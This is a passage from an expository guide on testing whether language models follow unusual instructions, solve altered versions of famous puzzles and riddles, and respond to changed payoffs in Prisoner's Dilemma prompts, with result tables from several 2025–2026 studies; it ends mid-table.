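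Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used instructions that leave little to interpret. They told models to select an incorrect option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment or return twice the answer to a sum. They took the items a model answered correctly under the ordinary instruction and defined the failure rate as the share on which it still gave the same answer under the new instruction.

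They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, without letting it reason first. On multiple-choice questions, the failure rates of the smallest and largest were:

| Test | 0.8 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (RACE-Middle) | 95.7% | 4.2% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| School science (OpenBookQA) | 70.6% | 1.4% |

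Guessing among four options would give a failure rate of about 25%, so the smallest model was following its habit and the largest was following the instruction. Results for the models in between depended more on the exact wording. On one set of arithmetic problems, though, the largest model went back to the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

A tester should report how often the model gives the requested answer, as well as how often it fails by giving the ordinary one. A model that should double 12 but answers 17 has avoided the ordinary answer without following the instruction, so a low failure rate doesn't by itself prove compliance.

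### High scores from prompts that seem unrelated

Irrelevant text can even raise a score. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that avoid all mention of the task but still improve accuracy. The search works as follows:

1. A language model writes 24 prompts. It must avoid the vocabulary of the task and any advice on how to solve it, but still tell the model under test to answer the question.
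2. A filter rejects prompts that contain forbidden words, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics.
3. The model under test answers training questions with each remaining prompt.
4. The writing model turns the five best prompts into 24 new ones, and the cycle repeats for three rounds.
5. A separate set of questions decides the winner, which then faces the test questions.

One winning prompt for grade-school mathematics asks the model to play an archivist who burns a scroll until only one symbol is left. The table compares average accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and story-based reasoning. The seven ordinary prompts are general-purpose, such as a request to think step by step. PromptWizard optimises a prompt for a known task.

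| Model | Best ordinary prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompt for each benchmark | One spurious prompt for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

The spurious prompts performed about as well as the best ordinary prompt on the two small models and much better than it on the two larger ones. But the input still included the user's question, so the model did not need the system prompt to identify the task. The prompt could help in other ways, such as by changing the length or format of the answer.

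Answer length probably explains part of the gain. Batorski and colleagues cut every answer off at 256 tokens, and several of the ordinary prompts ask for written steps, which can use up the limit before the model reaches its final answer. The single prompt that worked best for Qwen3.5-27B across all benchmarks names no subject, but it tells the model to discard any introduction or explanation and output only the result, which is useful under a tight limit.

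The prompts generally transferred poorly. On grade-school mathematics, OLMo-3-7B scored 90% with a prompt found on that benchmark, 85% with one found on harder mathematics, and 14% with one found on medical questions. Batorski and colleagues infer that the effects are specific to a particular pairing of model and benchmark. A mismatch in answer format may also have lowered the last score, since their published prompts for multiple-choice tests ask for an option letter, while the mathematics problems need a number. In that case, the low score would be a sign that the model was following part of its prompt.

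Batorski and colleagues also searched for "spurious prompts", which push a model towards a particular answer without asking for it. When told directly to always pick the first answer, OLMo-3-7B chose option A on 71% of hard science questions (GPQA) but on only 24% of easier ones (OpenBookQA), about the rate expected if it had ignored the instruction. Spurious prompts raised the OpenBookQA figure to 74%. Their published example describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud and tells the model to dispel the rest. This prompt shares no words with "pick option A" but means much the same, so a model that obeys it is responding to meaning.

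A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers replaced most of the wording, including the story, with gibberish and kept a few English phrases about the answer format. Without the story, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on GPQA stayed at about 55%, but the share of questions on which it chose option A under the steering prompts fell from nearly 100% to 57%.

A higher score after adding an instruction therefore doesn't show that the model used the instruction's information about the task. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, cites a similar result that randomly sampled rules worked about as well as rules people had selected.

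### Instructions that overturn a habit

Some unusual instructions are sensible but go against convention. For example, a programmer may have to use a copying tool that takes the destination before the source. There is less reason to read such an instruction as meaning something else, because such tools exist and the rule is explicit.

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, included this case in a benchmark of whether models keep applying something they have just learned. In the relevant part, 100 items teach a rule and then test it:

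1. One to three turns of conversation state the rule, with examples. In one item, the command copy_file takes the destination before the source.
2. Ten to fifteen turns of related but misleading conversation follow, about other file operations for instance.
3. The user makes a new request without repeating the rule, and only the first answer counts.

Other items redefine a mathematical operator, forbid a square on a board or require a fixed greeting. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the 17 models on this part, with 76.7%. GPT-5 scored 75.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B came last with 46.7%. Five doctoral students in computer science each scored 100%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

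These scores pool all the rules, so they don't show how often reversed arguments caused errors. They also don't separate errors caused by habit from those caused by forgetting. In preliminary tests, average accuracy was 58% with about 200 tokens of intervening conversation and 50% with 500, and it stayed there up to 2,000. The models failed often even at 200 tokens, so distance alone probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

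The published copying example can also be read another way. The first user asks how to use copy_file, but the final question is only how to copy a file from one folder to another. A model that answers with the operating system's ordinary copy command gives a workable answer, even though it misses what the example is meant to test. The students answered all 300 items of the full benchmark, so they had many chances to learn that the earlier rule was meant to apply.

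A tester can isolate the habit by adding three versions of the item. In the first, the tester asks the question straight after the rule, to check whether the model understood it. In the second, the tester teaches the conventional order and keeps the same conversation between the rule and the question. In the third, the tester teaches an order for an invented command with no familiar convention. If the model remembers the order for the invented command but reverses the one it was taught for copy_file, habit is the likely cause.

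The problem persists in more recent models. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 frontier models as coding agents on 256 rules, and every model did worse on rules that opposed its default behaviour. According to *ReFormBench* (2026), *Harness-IF* identified those defaults by observing the models with the rules withheld. *ReFormBench* similarly tests formatting by taking a model's unconstrained answer to a question and then asking for a format that requires a change. Observing a model's habits is better than guessing them. An earlier benchmark, *Inverse IFEval* (2025), instead used instructions written to contradict common training conventions.

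### Choosing a replacement and reading the result

To test whether a score depends on the instruction's content, the tester should replace the instruction with an irrelevant text of the same length and keep the answer format unchanged. Testing whether the model can be redirected requires a misleading instruction, conflict items and human answers. To test whether a clear rule prevails over a familiar one, the tester can use an instruction that overturns a habit or flip the payoffs in a well-known game.

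In each case, the tester should count which answer the model gave, not just its accuracy on the original task.

| Replacement | What the model does | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Scores as before | The rest of the prompt reveals the task | Use inputs that would suit two different tasks |
| Irrelevant | Scores lower | It needed the instruction, or the new text disrupted it | Try other irrelevant texts |
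| Misleading | Does the original task | Habit or charitable reinterpretation | Ask people, and say that the instruction is intentional |
| Misleading | Does the new task | It follows the instruction | Reword the instruction |
| Misleading | Does neither | It is confused or cannot do the new task | Test the new task on unfamiliar material |
| Against a habit | Reverts to the convention | Habit or forgetting | Ask straight after the rule, and use an invented command |
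| Against a habit | Applies the new rule | It follows the rule, or tends to expect a reversal | Teach the conventional rule in the same way |

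## Altering familiar puzzles so that the known answer is wrong

Almost every copy of a famous puzzle comes with the same answer, so a model develops a habit of giving that answer. A tester can change one condition so that the usual answer is wrong. The familiar wording is then the cue, and the changed condition is the part of the instruction that the model has to act on.

The procedure has four steps:

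1. Choose a puzzle that the model has probably seen, and check that it gives the standard answer.
2. Change a condition so that the standard answer fails, preferably in a way that makes the new answer obvious.
3. Leave the rest of the wording as close to the original as possible.
4. Write another version with the same logic in an unfamiliar setting, to serve as the capability control.

### One puzzle in full

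*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker. The second closes every second locker. The third changes every third locker, opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open, and so on until 100 people have passed. The task is to work out how many lockers are open at the end.

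Locker $n$ changes once for each divisor of $n$. Divisors come in pairs, such as 3 and 4 for locker 12, so most lockers change an even number of times and end up closed. A square number has one divisor that pairs with itself, so the 10 lockers numbered 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 change an odd number of times and end up open.

In the altered version, only the first two people walk past. The first opens every locker and the second closes every other one, which leaves 50 open. One of Google's Gemini models gave 10 as the answer to both versions. Nothing in the altered text leads to 10, though an arithmetic slip might have produced 49 or 51.

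### Trivialised puzzles and new settings

Malek and colleagues altered 97 well-known puzzles in this way and gave both versions to ten models. Four people graded the answers and noted which wrong answers to the altered puzzles repeated the old solution almost exactly.

| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles | Wrong answers that repeated the old solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 18% | 40 |
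| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 49% | 14 |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 20 |
| o3 | 88% | 74% | Not graded |

All ten models did worse on the easier puzzles. OpenAI's o1 got 39 of them wrong, and 32 of those answers contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzles.

A model may also be relying on recall when its answer is right. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They cannot, because two of the colours would both have to reach zero, which would make their numbers equal. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3, and the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3, so no two colours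 can ever be equal.

The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro repeated the old remainder argument, made a mistake in it and answered "no". The o1 model repeated the same argument, found that it didn't rule out an all-maroon island and answered "yes". That answer is correct but doesn't follow from the argument, because an outcome that one argument fails to rule out may still be impossible. A tester who scored only the final answers would have counted it as a success.

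For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a version in a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. A model that fails the altered puzzle because it cannot do the reasoning should fail this version too.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
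| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. So the familiar wording explains part of the failure, but far from all of it, because GPT-4o still got nearly half of the puzzles wrong when the wording was new. o3 did no worse on the altered versions of these 64 puzzles than on the originals.

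The way Malek and colleagues chose the items exaggerates the benefit of a new setting. They told puzzle writers to check that large models still failed each altered puzzle and to try again if not, which lowers the scores on those puzzles. They had o1 or a Gemini model write each new-setting version and kept it only if the same model could then solve it, which raises the scores in the new setting. This second filter is less of a concern for GPT-4o, which wrote none of the new-setting versions and gained the most. Choosing the items in advance, as the CORE-100 researchers did, would avoid both problems.

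### Several alterations of each puzzle

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, started from 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 alterations by hand, about six for each puzzle. They tested eleven models. They report that the best models were close to perfect on the originals. On the alterations, the six commercial models scored as follows:

| Model | Altered puzzles solved |
|---|---|
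| o3 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 30% |

Five small open models scored between 22% (Mistral 7B) and 50% (Qwen 2.5 7B).

In one of the original puzzles, an ant stands at each corner of a triangle and sets off along an edge in a random direction. The ants avoid a head-on collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the probability is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

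The paper's abstract says that the models do significantly worse than people on the altered puzzles, but the paper gives no accuracy for human solvers. Its human scores are the grades that three people gave the models' answers. The paper also doesn't test versions of the puzzles in a new setting, so its percentages don't separate errors from recalling the known answer from errors from being unable to solve the puzzle.

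### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues, who wrote the altered cowboy riddle, tested people as well as models. They removed the trick from 30 genuine riddles to make 30 look-alikes with literal answers. They gave every item to each of nine models ten times. They also had 100 adults each answer three genuine riddles and three look-alikes on paper, and excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle.

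The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. People did better on the look-alikes, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the genuine riddles. The table also lists the share of genuine riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the opening.

| | Completed from the opening | Genuine riddles | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
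| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| People | | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Fascendini and colleagues also report that accuracy ranged from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those figures pool the two kinds of item and conceal most of the effect. Pooled, the models scored 68% and people 66%, which looks like a tie. On the look-alikes alone, the models ranged from 35% to 86%. (A regression that allows for differences between riddles puts the two ends at 30% and 91%.)

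The comparison between models and people is fairer on the look-alikes than on the genuine riddles. The researchers excluded people who already knew a riddle, but they could not do the same with models, because most of the riddles were probably in the models' training data.

### How to show that recall is the cause

A model may score lower on altered puzzles because it recalls the familiar answer, because it can't solve the altered version, or because it has a general habit of looking for tricks. Three kinds of evidence help separate these explanations.

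A wrong answer that matches the original puzzle's solution suggests that the model answered the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one. The match is stronger evidence when the model was less likely to give that answer anyway. An answer of 10 to the altered locker puzzle is strong evidence, but an answer of "no" to the altered chameleon puzzle is weak evidence on its own. A model that guessed would say "no" half the time, so the tester also has to read the model's reasoning.

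The borrowed solution may also come from a different puzzle. In one of Malek and colleagues' alterations, a man in the dark needs one sock for each foot and the colours don't matter, so he needs two. The o1 model answered four, which is the solution to another well-known sock puzzle, where he needs a matching pair and there are three colours.

Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the models' errors on look-alikes used a non-literal reading. This supports the claim that the riddle's form triggered the error, but it doesn't show whether the models recalled a particular answer or habitually expected a trick. One of their riddles describes something with pointed fangs that joins things with a single bite, and the answer is a stapler. In the look-alike, the bite injects venom, and the answer is a venomous snake. A model that answered "a stapler" to the look-alike would be repeating the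 old solution, whereas one that invented a new pun would only be treating the text as a riddle.

**If the model solves the same logic in a new setting**, that is evidence that it can do the reasoning, subject to the same reservations about selection as Malek and colleagues' results. It doesn't rule out recall, because the model may still recognise the chameleon puzzle behind the football fans. Its score would then understate how well it could do on an unfamiliar problem.

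**The model can complete the original text.** Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of a genuine riddle and asked for the rest, word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot. The first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, while at 60% what remained was mostly a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could supply without knowing the riddle. They scored the completions with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap:

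$$F = \frac{2L}{m + n},$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of words in the completion and in the true ending, and $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the true ending has 12 words and the model writes 13, of which 11 match in order, then $F = 22/25 = 0.88$. The researchers counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim.

They then checked whether a model's recall of a riddle predicted its accuracy. For each standard deviation of extra overlap, the odds of solving the genuine riddle rose by a factor of 1.43, and the odds of solving its look-alike fell by a factor of 0.76. With that much extra overlap, a model that would otherwise be right half the time would solve the genuine riddle 59% of the time and the look-alike 43% of the time. The effects are modest, but they go in opposite directions. If high overlap were merely a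 sign of a better model or an easier riddle, it should have helped on both versions.

A model can know a riddle's text and still solve its look-alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the text of the same share of riddles, yet one scored 86% on the look-alikes and the other 35%. Both had the old answers available, but the lower-scoring model gave them more often despite the changed condition. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle almost word for word, but it probably knew many more, since it paraphrased many others closely and solved 74% of the genuine riddles.

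None of the three studies collected all of this evidence on the same puzzles. Malek and colleagues compared the errors with the old solutions and used new settings, but did not test whether the models could complete the original puzzles. Fascendini and colleagues tested whether models could complete the originals, but used no new settings. For stronger evidence, a tester can count only the puzzles where the model completes the original, solves the new-setting version and gives the old answer to the altered one. This count will miss some cases of recall, but the errors it includes are unlikely to be explained by an inability to solve the puzzle.

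### The alteration may look like a typing error

Someone who knows a puzzle well may take a changed digit for a misprint and answer the question they think the writer meant. In the ants puzzle, one model wrote that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count this as a failure, but the altered phrase is odd enough to make the correction reasonable.

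How reasonable such a correction is depends on two quantities:

$$\text{odds of a slip} = \frac{\text{how often people mean the original}}{\text{how often people mean the altered version}} \times q,$$

where $q$ is the probability that someone who means the original writes exactly the altered text by mistake. Suppose people mean the original 10,000 times as often. If the alteration is a single digit, $q$ might be 1 in 2,000, and a slip is then five times as likely as a deliberate change. If the alteration takes several changes that fit together, $q$ might be 1 in 100,000 or less, and a deliberate change is ten times as likely. One of Fascendini and colleagues' look-alikes is of this safer kind. In the original riddle, three girls share one umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. The look-alike gives them three umbrellas and also says that the walk is rainy.

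Testing a version in a new setting doesn't answer this objection, because a model that corrects supposed misprints and a model that recalls the old solution would both fail the altered chameleon puzzle and solve the one about football fans. The human results don't answer it either, because most of the people in Fascendini and colleagues' study had never come across the riddles and so had no original to correct the text towards.

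The models' written answers are more useful. In another of Malek and colleagues' puzzles, four people and their supplies have to cross a river in a boat that can carry 100 kg, which the altered version changes to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated the total load as 290 kg and wrote that this was within the limit, but then wrote that they couldn't all go at once and planned five crossings. Treating 300 as a misprint for 100 wouldn't explain the plan, which puts 170 kg on board in one trip. An altered riddle about ducks puts four ducks and a chicken in a line and a fifth duck to one side. The o1 model still answered three, as in the original, and accounted for the chicken with an invented explanation that "Chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks.

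Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a prompt that comes close to directly testing whether models treat the changes as misprints. It told the models to read the problem twice, not to use memorised solutions and not to assume a "standard" interpretation. Accuracy on the five open models rose by 5 to 10 points, but most of the failures remained. The prompt also asked for step-by-step work and a final check, which may explain most of the gain. Small models may also ignore such a prompt. Telling the models that the wording is intentional, as with odd instructions, would be a cleaner test.

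### The altered item may be ambiguous

Removing the point of a puzzle often leaves a strange question that can have more than one good answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues altered a riddle in which a condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. In the original, the lions are the safest choice because they must be dead. In the altered version, the lions have gone only three days without food, and the first room is "full of fireplace of raging fires". The intended answer is the first room, because a fire in a fireplace does no harm. The models chose the lions and claimed that three days without food would have killed or disabled them. That is a poor argument, but a room full of raging fires isn't obviously safe either. Fascendini and colleagues' version of the riddle is less ambiguous, because the first door leads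 to an empty room.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to deal with ambiguity by rewording a puzzle whenever a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended, and by turning 43 open questions into closed ones. The results were mixed, and the right answer to one of the closed questions is itself a trick. In that puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge and without getting any fur wet, and the choice is between whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The right answer is that the dog is bald.

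Fascendini and colleagues' permissive answer key serves the same purpose. Malek and colleagues aimed for answers that were obvious from common sense, and all four graders had to agree on any answer that was hard to judge.

Ambiguity can account for nearly all of an apparent failure. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats a test in which Apple researchers added a supposedly irrelevant remark containing a number to school mathematics problems. In the original test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% to 63%. For the new study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 such remarks, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. One rejected remark said that a product had been sold at a different price the month before, which could leave a reader unsure which price to use. When all 945 remarks were used, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a drop similar to the original one. With only the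 117, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-5.5 made that selection, and it may have rejected the remarks that tend to mislead models. Claude Opus, used as a second checker, kept 36% of the remarks, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drop disappeared with its selection too. Human judgments would be a better check.

### The altered item may be harder

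An alteration can unintentionally make a problem harder, for example by introducing larger numbers. Malek and colleagues address this concern best, because they simplified the puzzles and then showed that models did better on the same simplified logic in a new setting. Fascendini and colleagues report that people found the look-alikes much easier than the genuine riddles. Problems that are easy for people may still be hard for a model, but most of the look-alikes require very little, such as knowing that the day after Sunday is Monday. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues aimed to preserve each puzzle's reasoning structure, but without human scores or new settings they cannot show that the altered puzzles were no harder than the originals.

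### How far the failure has shrunk

Newer models have generally done better, but unevenly. In Malek and colleagues' full set, the drop from original to altered puzzles was 56 points for GPT-4o, 27 for o1 and 13 for o3. On Fascendini and colleagues' riddles, the drop was 47 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 63 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about as old as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Extended reasoning was off in that study. Turning it on may reduce the problem, although reasoning models sometimes override stated conditions too.

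There seem to be no published results on these three puzzle sets for models released in the second half of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reported 17.8% for GPT-4o, about what guessing among six options would give, and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Tabbit, a browser company, recorded leaderboard scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro on 8 September 2026 (*SimpleBench*, 2026). The human average of 83.7% comes from only nine people.

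Current models have therefore caught up with people on ordinary trick questions. This is only weak evidence that they can solve altered puzzles, because models that do well on one don't reliably do well on the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% on SimpleBench and Llama 3.3 70B scored 20%, yet Llama did slightly better on Fascendini and colleagues' look-alikes, scoring 50% to Gemini's 47%. Practice at spotting tricks may even make a model worse at riddles that have none.

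To find out how a current model behaves, a tester has to run the test on it, preferably with new alterations. Malek and colleagues published their puzzles in 2025, so later models may have trained on the altered versions and their answers.

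## Changing names and payoffs in strategic games

Familiar wording is easier to change separately from the decisive condition in a strategic game than in a riddle, where both are often contained in the same few words. In a Prisoner's Dilemma prompt, the game's name, the words for the two actions and the payoffs are separate parts. The payoffs belong to the instruction, while the name and action words are potential cues because many texts about the game use them alongside the same standard advice.

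Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A common version gives these points, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates, which means that it pays A more whatever B does. The same is true for B, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Other numbers create the same dilemma as long as a player's outcomes keep this order:

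$$\text{defect alone} > \text{both cooperate} > \text{both defect} > \text{cooperate alone}.$$

However, cooperating can be a good choice when the players will meet again and don't know when the game ends, because it can lead the other player to cooperate later. Most of the experiments below use repeated games, so a high rate of cooperation alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. A clearer sign is that a model makes the same choices after the payoffs change, or different choices when only the wording changes.

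### Swapping the payoffs

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo. The payoffs were years in prison, so lower is better. In the flipped version, Ong exchanged "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the rules:

| Choices | A's sentence, standard | A's sentence, flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 year | 3 years |
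| A cooperates, B defects | 5 years | 0 years |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0 years | 5 years |
| Both defect | 3 years | 1 year |

The prompt came in three phrasings. One named the game as an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and another dropped the name but kept the prisoners and the action words. The third, neutral phrasing described a competition in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars. Ong recorded only the first round, with 20 runs per cell. The table shows how often the models chose "defect" (Y in the neutral phrasing), first in the standard game and then in the flipped one.

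| Phrasing | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, direct | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | Mistral-Nemo, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Name removed | 0%, 35% | 0%, 70% | 10%, 15% | 0%, 0% |
| Neutral | 5%, 100% | 25%, 70% | 11%, 75% | 0%, 90% |

Ong concludes that the models failed to adapt to the flipped payoffs in the named game. The zeros for the flipped game don't show this on their own, because "cooperate" is the dominant action there. Cooperating gives A 3 years instead of 5 if B cooperates, and none instead of 1 if B defects. A tester who saw only the flipped game might have concluded that the models played it perfectly.

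The evidence comes from comparing the two games. They are the same game with the labels exchanged, so a player who considers only the payoffs should exchange the labels too, whether that player prefers the dominant action or the one that is better for both. If $d$ is the rate of choosing "defect", such a player has

$$d_{\text{standard}} + d_{\text{flipped}} = 1.$$

In the named game, the sum is 0 in all four columns. Under the neutral phrasing, it is between 0.86 and 1.05, so both models could respond to the payoffs. They mostly chose the option that is better for both players, and they switched letters when that option was assigned to the other letter.

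Removing only the name changed GPT-4o's direct answers in the flipped game from no defections to defections in 14 of 20 runs. The effect of the neutral phrasing is harder to interpret because that phrasing changes the prisoners, the action words and the currency at once. The order of the rules also remains a cue, because the first rule in both versions describes the outcome in which both players choose the mutually better option. A model that picked the letter in the first rule would appear to follow the payoffs, so the tester should shuffle the rules.

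Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen the habit, since GPT-4o adapted in 35% of runs when it reasoned first and 70% when it didn't. But with only 20 runs in each condition, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 18 experiments. Under the neutral phrasing, GPT-4o adapted better with reasoning than without it.

In one written answer to the flipped game without the name, GPT-4o correctly stated the prison sentences for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but took the other two outcomes from the standard game. Ong blames this mistake for the model's choice to cooperate, but under the payoffs GPT-4o stated, defecting would be better for A whatever B did, and better for the pair as well. The mistake therefore can't explain the choice. A habit of cooperating in anything that looks like this game can explain it.

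### Removing one feature at a time

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, separated the features that Ong's neutral phrasing had changed together. They used Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. Two copies of a model played each other for 50 rounds, under an instruction to maximise their own total payoff, and answered with a single word. The prompt changed in five steps:

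1. The full prompt names the Prisoner's Dilemma and adds that both players defect in equilibrium.
2. The remark about the equilibrium disappears.
3. A neutral title, "Two-Player Decision Task", replaces the name.
4. Every payoff $x$ becomes $2x + 1$, so that 0, 1, 3 and 5 turn into 1, 3, 7 and 11. The ranking, and so the dilemma, stays the same.
5. "Circle" and "Square" replace "Cooperate" and "Defect".

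The table gives the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated, averaged over several runs.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No equilibrium remark | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

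The three larger models cooperated in at least 89% of rounds when the action words were present, and in 36% to 52% when they were removed. This is good evidence that the words were driving their cooperation, but it doesn't show that the models based their choices on the payoffs once the words were gone. The lower rates are about what random choices would give, and the results also depended on how the researchers sampled the answers. When Qwen 72B always gave its most probable answer, it chose the cooperative shape in every round.

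In the named game, Llama 8B defected almost every time, as a player who had worked out the dominant action would. Under the neutral title, with identical payoffs, it cooperated about half the time, and after a rescaling of the payoffs that makes no strategic difference, it always cooperated. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that its defection depended on recognising the game, which a test of the named game alone would not have shown.

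The steps come in a fixed order, so the effect of the action words is known only for prompts that no longer name the game. If the title had still said "Prisoner's Dilemma", the larger models might have kept cooperating even when the actions were called Circle and Square.

The wording didn't determine the models' choices under all conditions either. Llama 8B defected in the named game, and each larger model paired with it soon did too, so the larger models were responding to their partner's play. All three larger models also mostly defected against copies of themselves when they reasoned step by step before each move. However, the step-by-step prompt still contained the remark about the equilibrium, and the models may have been repeating it.

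### Games with no familiar surface

To check for general strategic skill, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs, all with the neutral title and the actions Circle and Square. Six were dilemmas like the original one. The cooperation rates reported for these six seem to cover only one of the two players. The three larger models no longer cooperated almost every time, and their rates ranged from 0% to 39%. Llama 8B's rate was 95% in one dilemma, 31% in another and close to zero in the rest.

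For all 48 games, the researchers measured the distance between the players' actual frequencies of play and the nearest equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players cooperate in shares $a$ and $b$ of the rounds, it is

$$d = \sqrt{2(a^2 + b^2)},$$

which is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. Qwen 72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen 32B in 17%, Llama 8B in 8% and Llama 70B in none.

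This standard is strict, because if both players stray equally often from an equilibrium with fixed actions, they must keep to it in at least 95% of rounds to pass. In three of the six random dilemmas, both copies of Llama 70B chose the dominant action in most rounds and still failed. In the 12 games whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise, though, no model came close to passing. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos write that a word-triggered circuit "rather than missing competence" suppresses equilibrium play. Their random games count against ruling out missing competence, since three of the four models showed little competence even with neutral wording.

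Newly generated games have other advantages over the classic ones. Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) point out in *GENSTRAT* that a fixed set of classic games may become too easy as models improve, and that we can't confidently generalise results on it to the varied situations in which people use models. They generate whole strategic environments instead.

### The late surge towards cooperation

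Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then looked inside the models for the effect of the words. They gave Llama 8B a set of 50 prompts with a made-up history in which both players had always defected. They compared the probabilities of the two action words at each layer using the logit lens, which decodes each layer's output as if it came from the last layer. "Defect" was more probable than "Cooperate" up to layer 23 of 32 (numbered from 0). The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 at layer 30 and fell to 0.39 at the last layer.

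| Model and action words | Highest probability of cooperating | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
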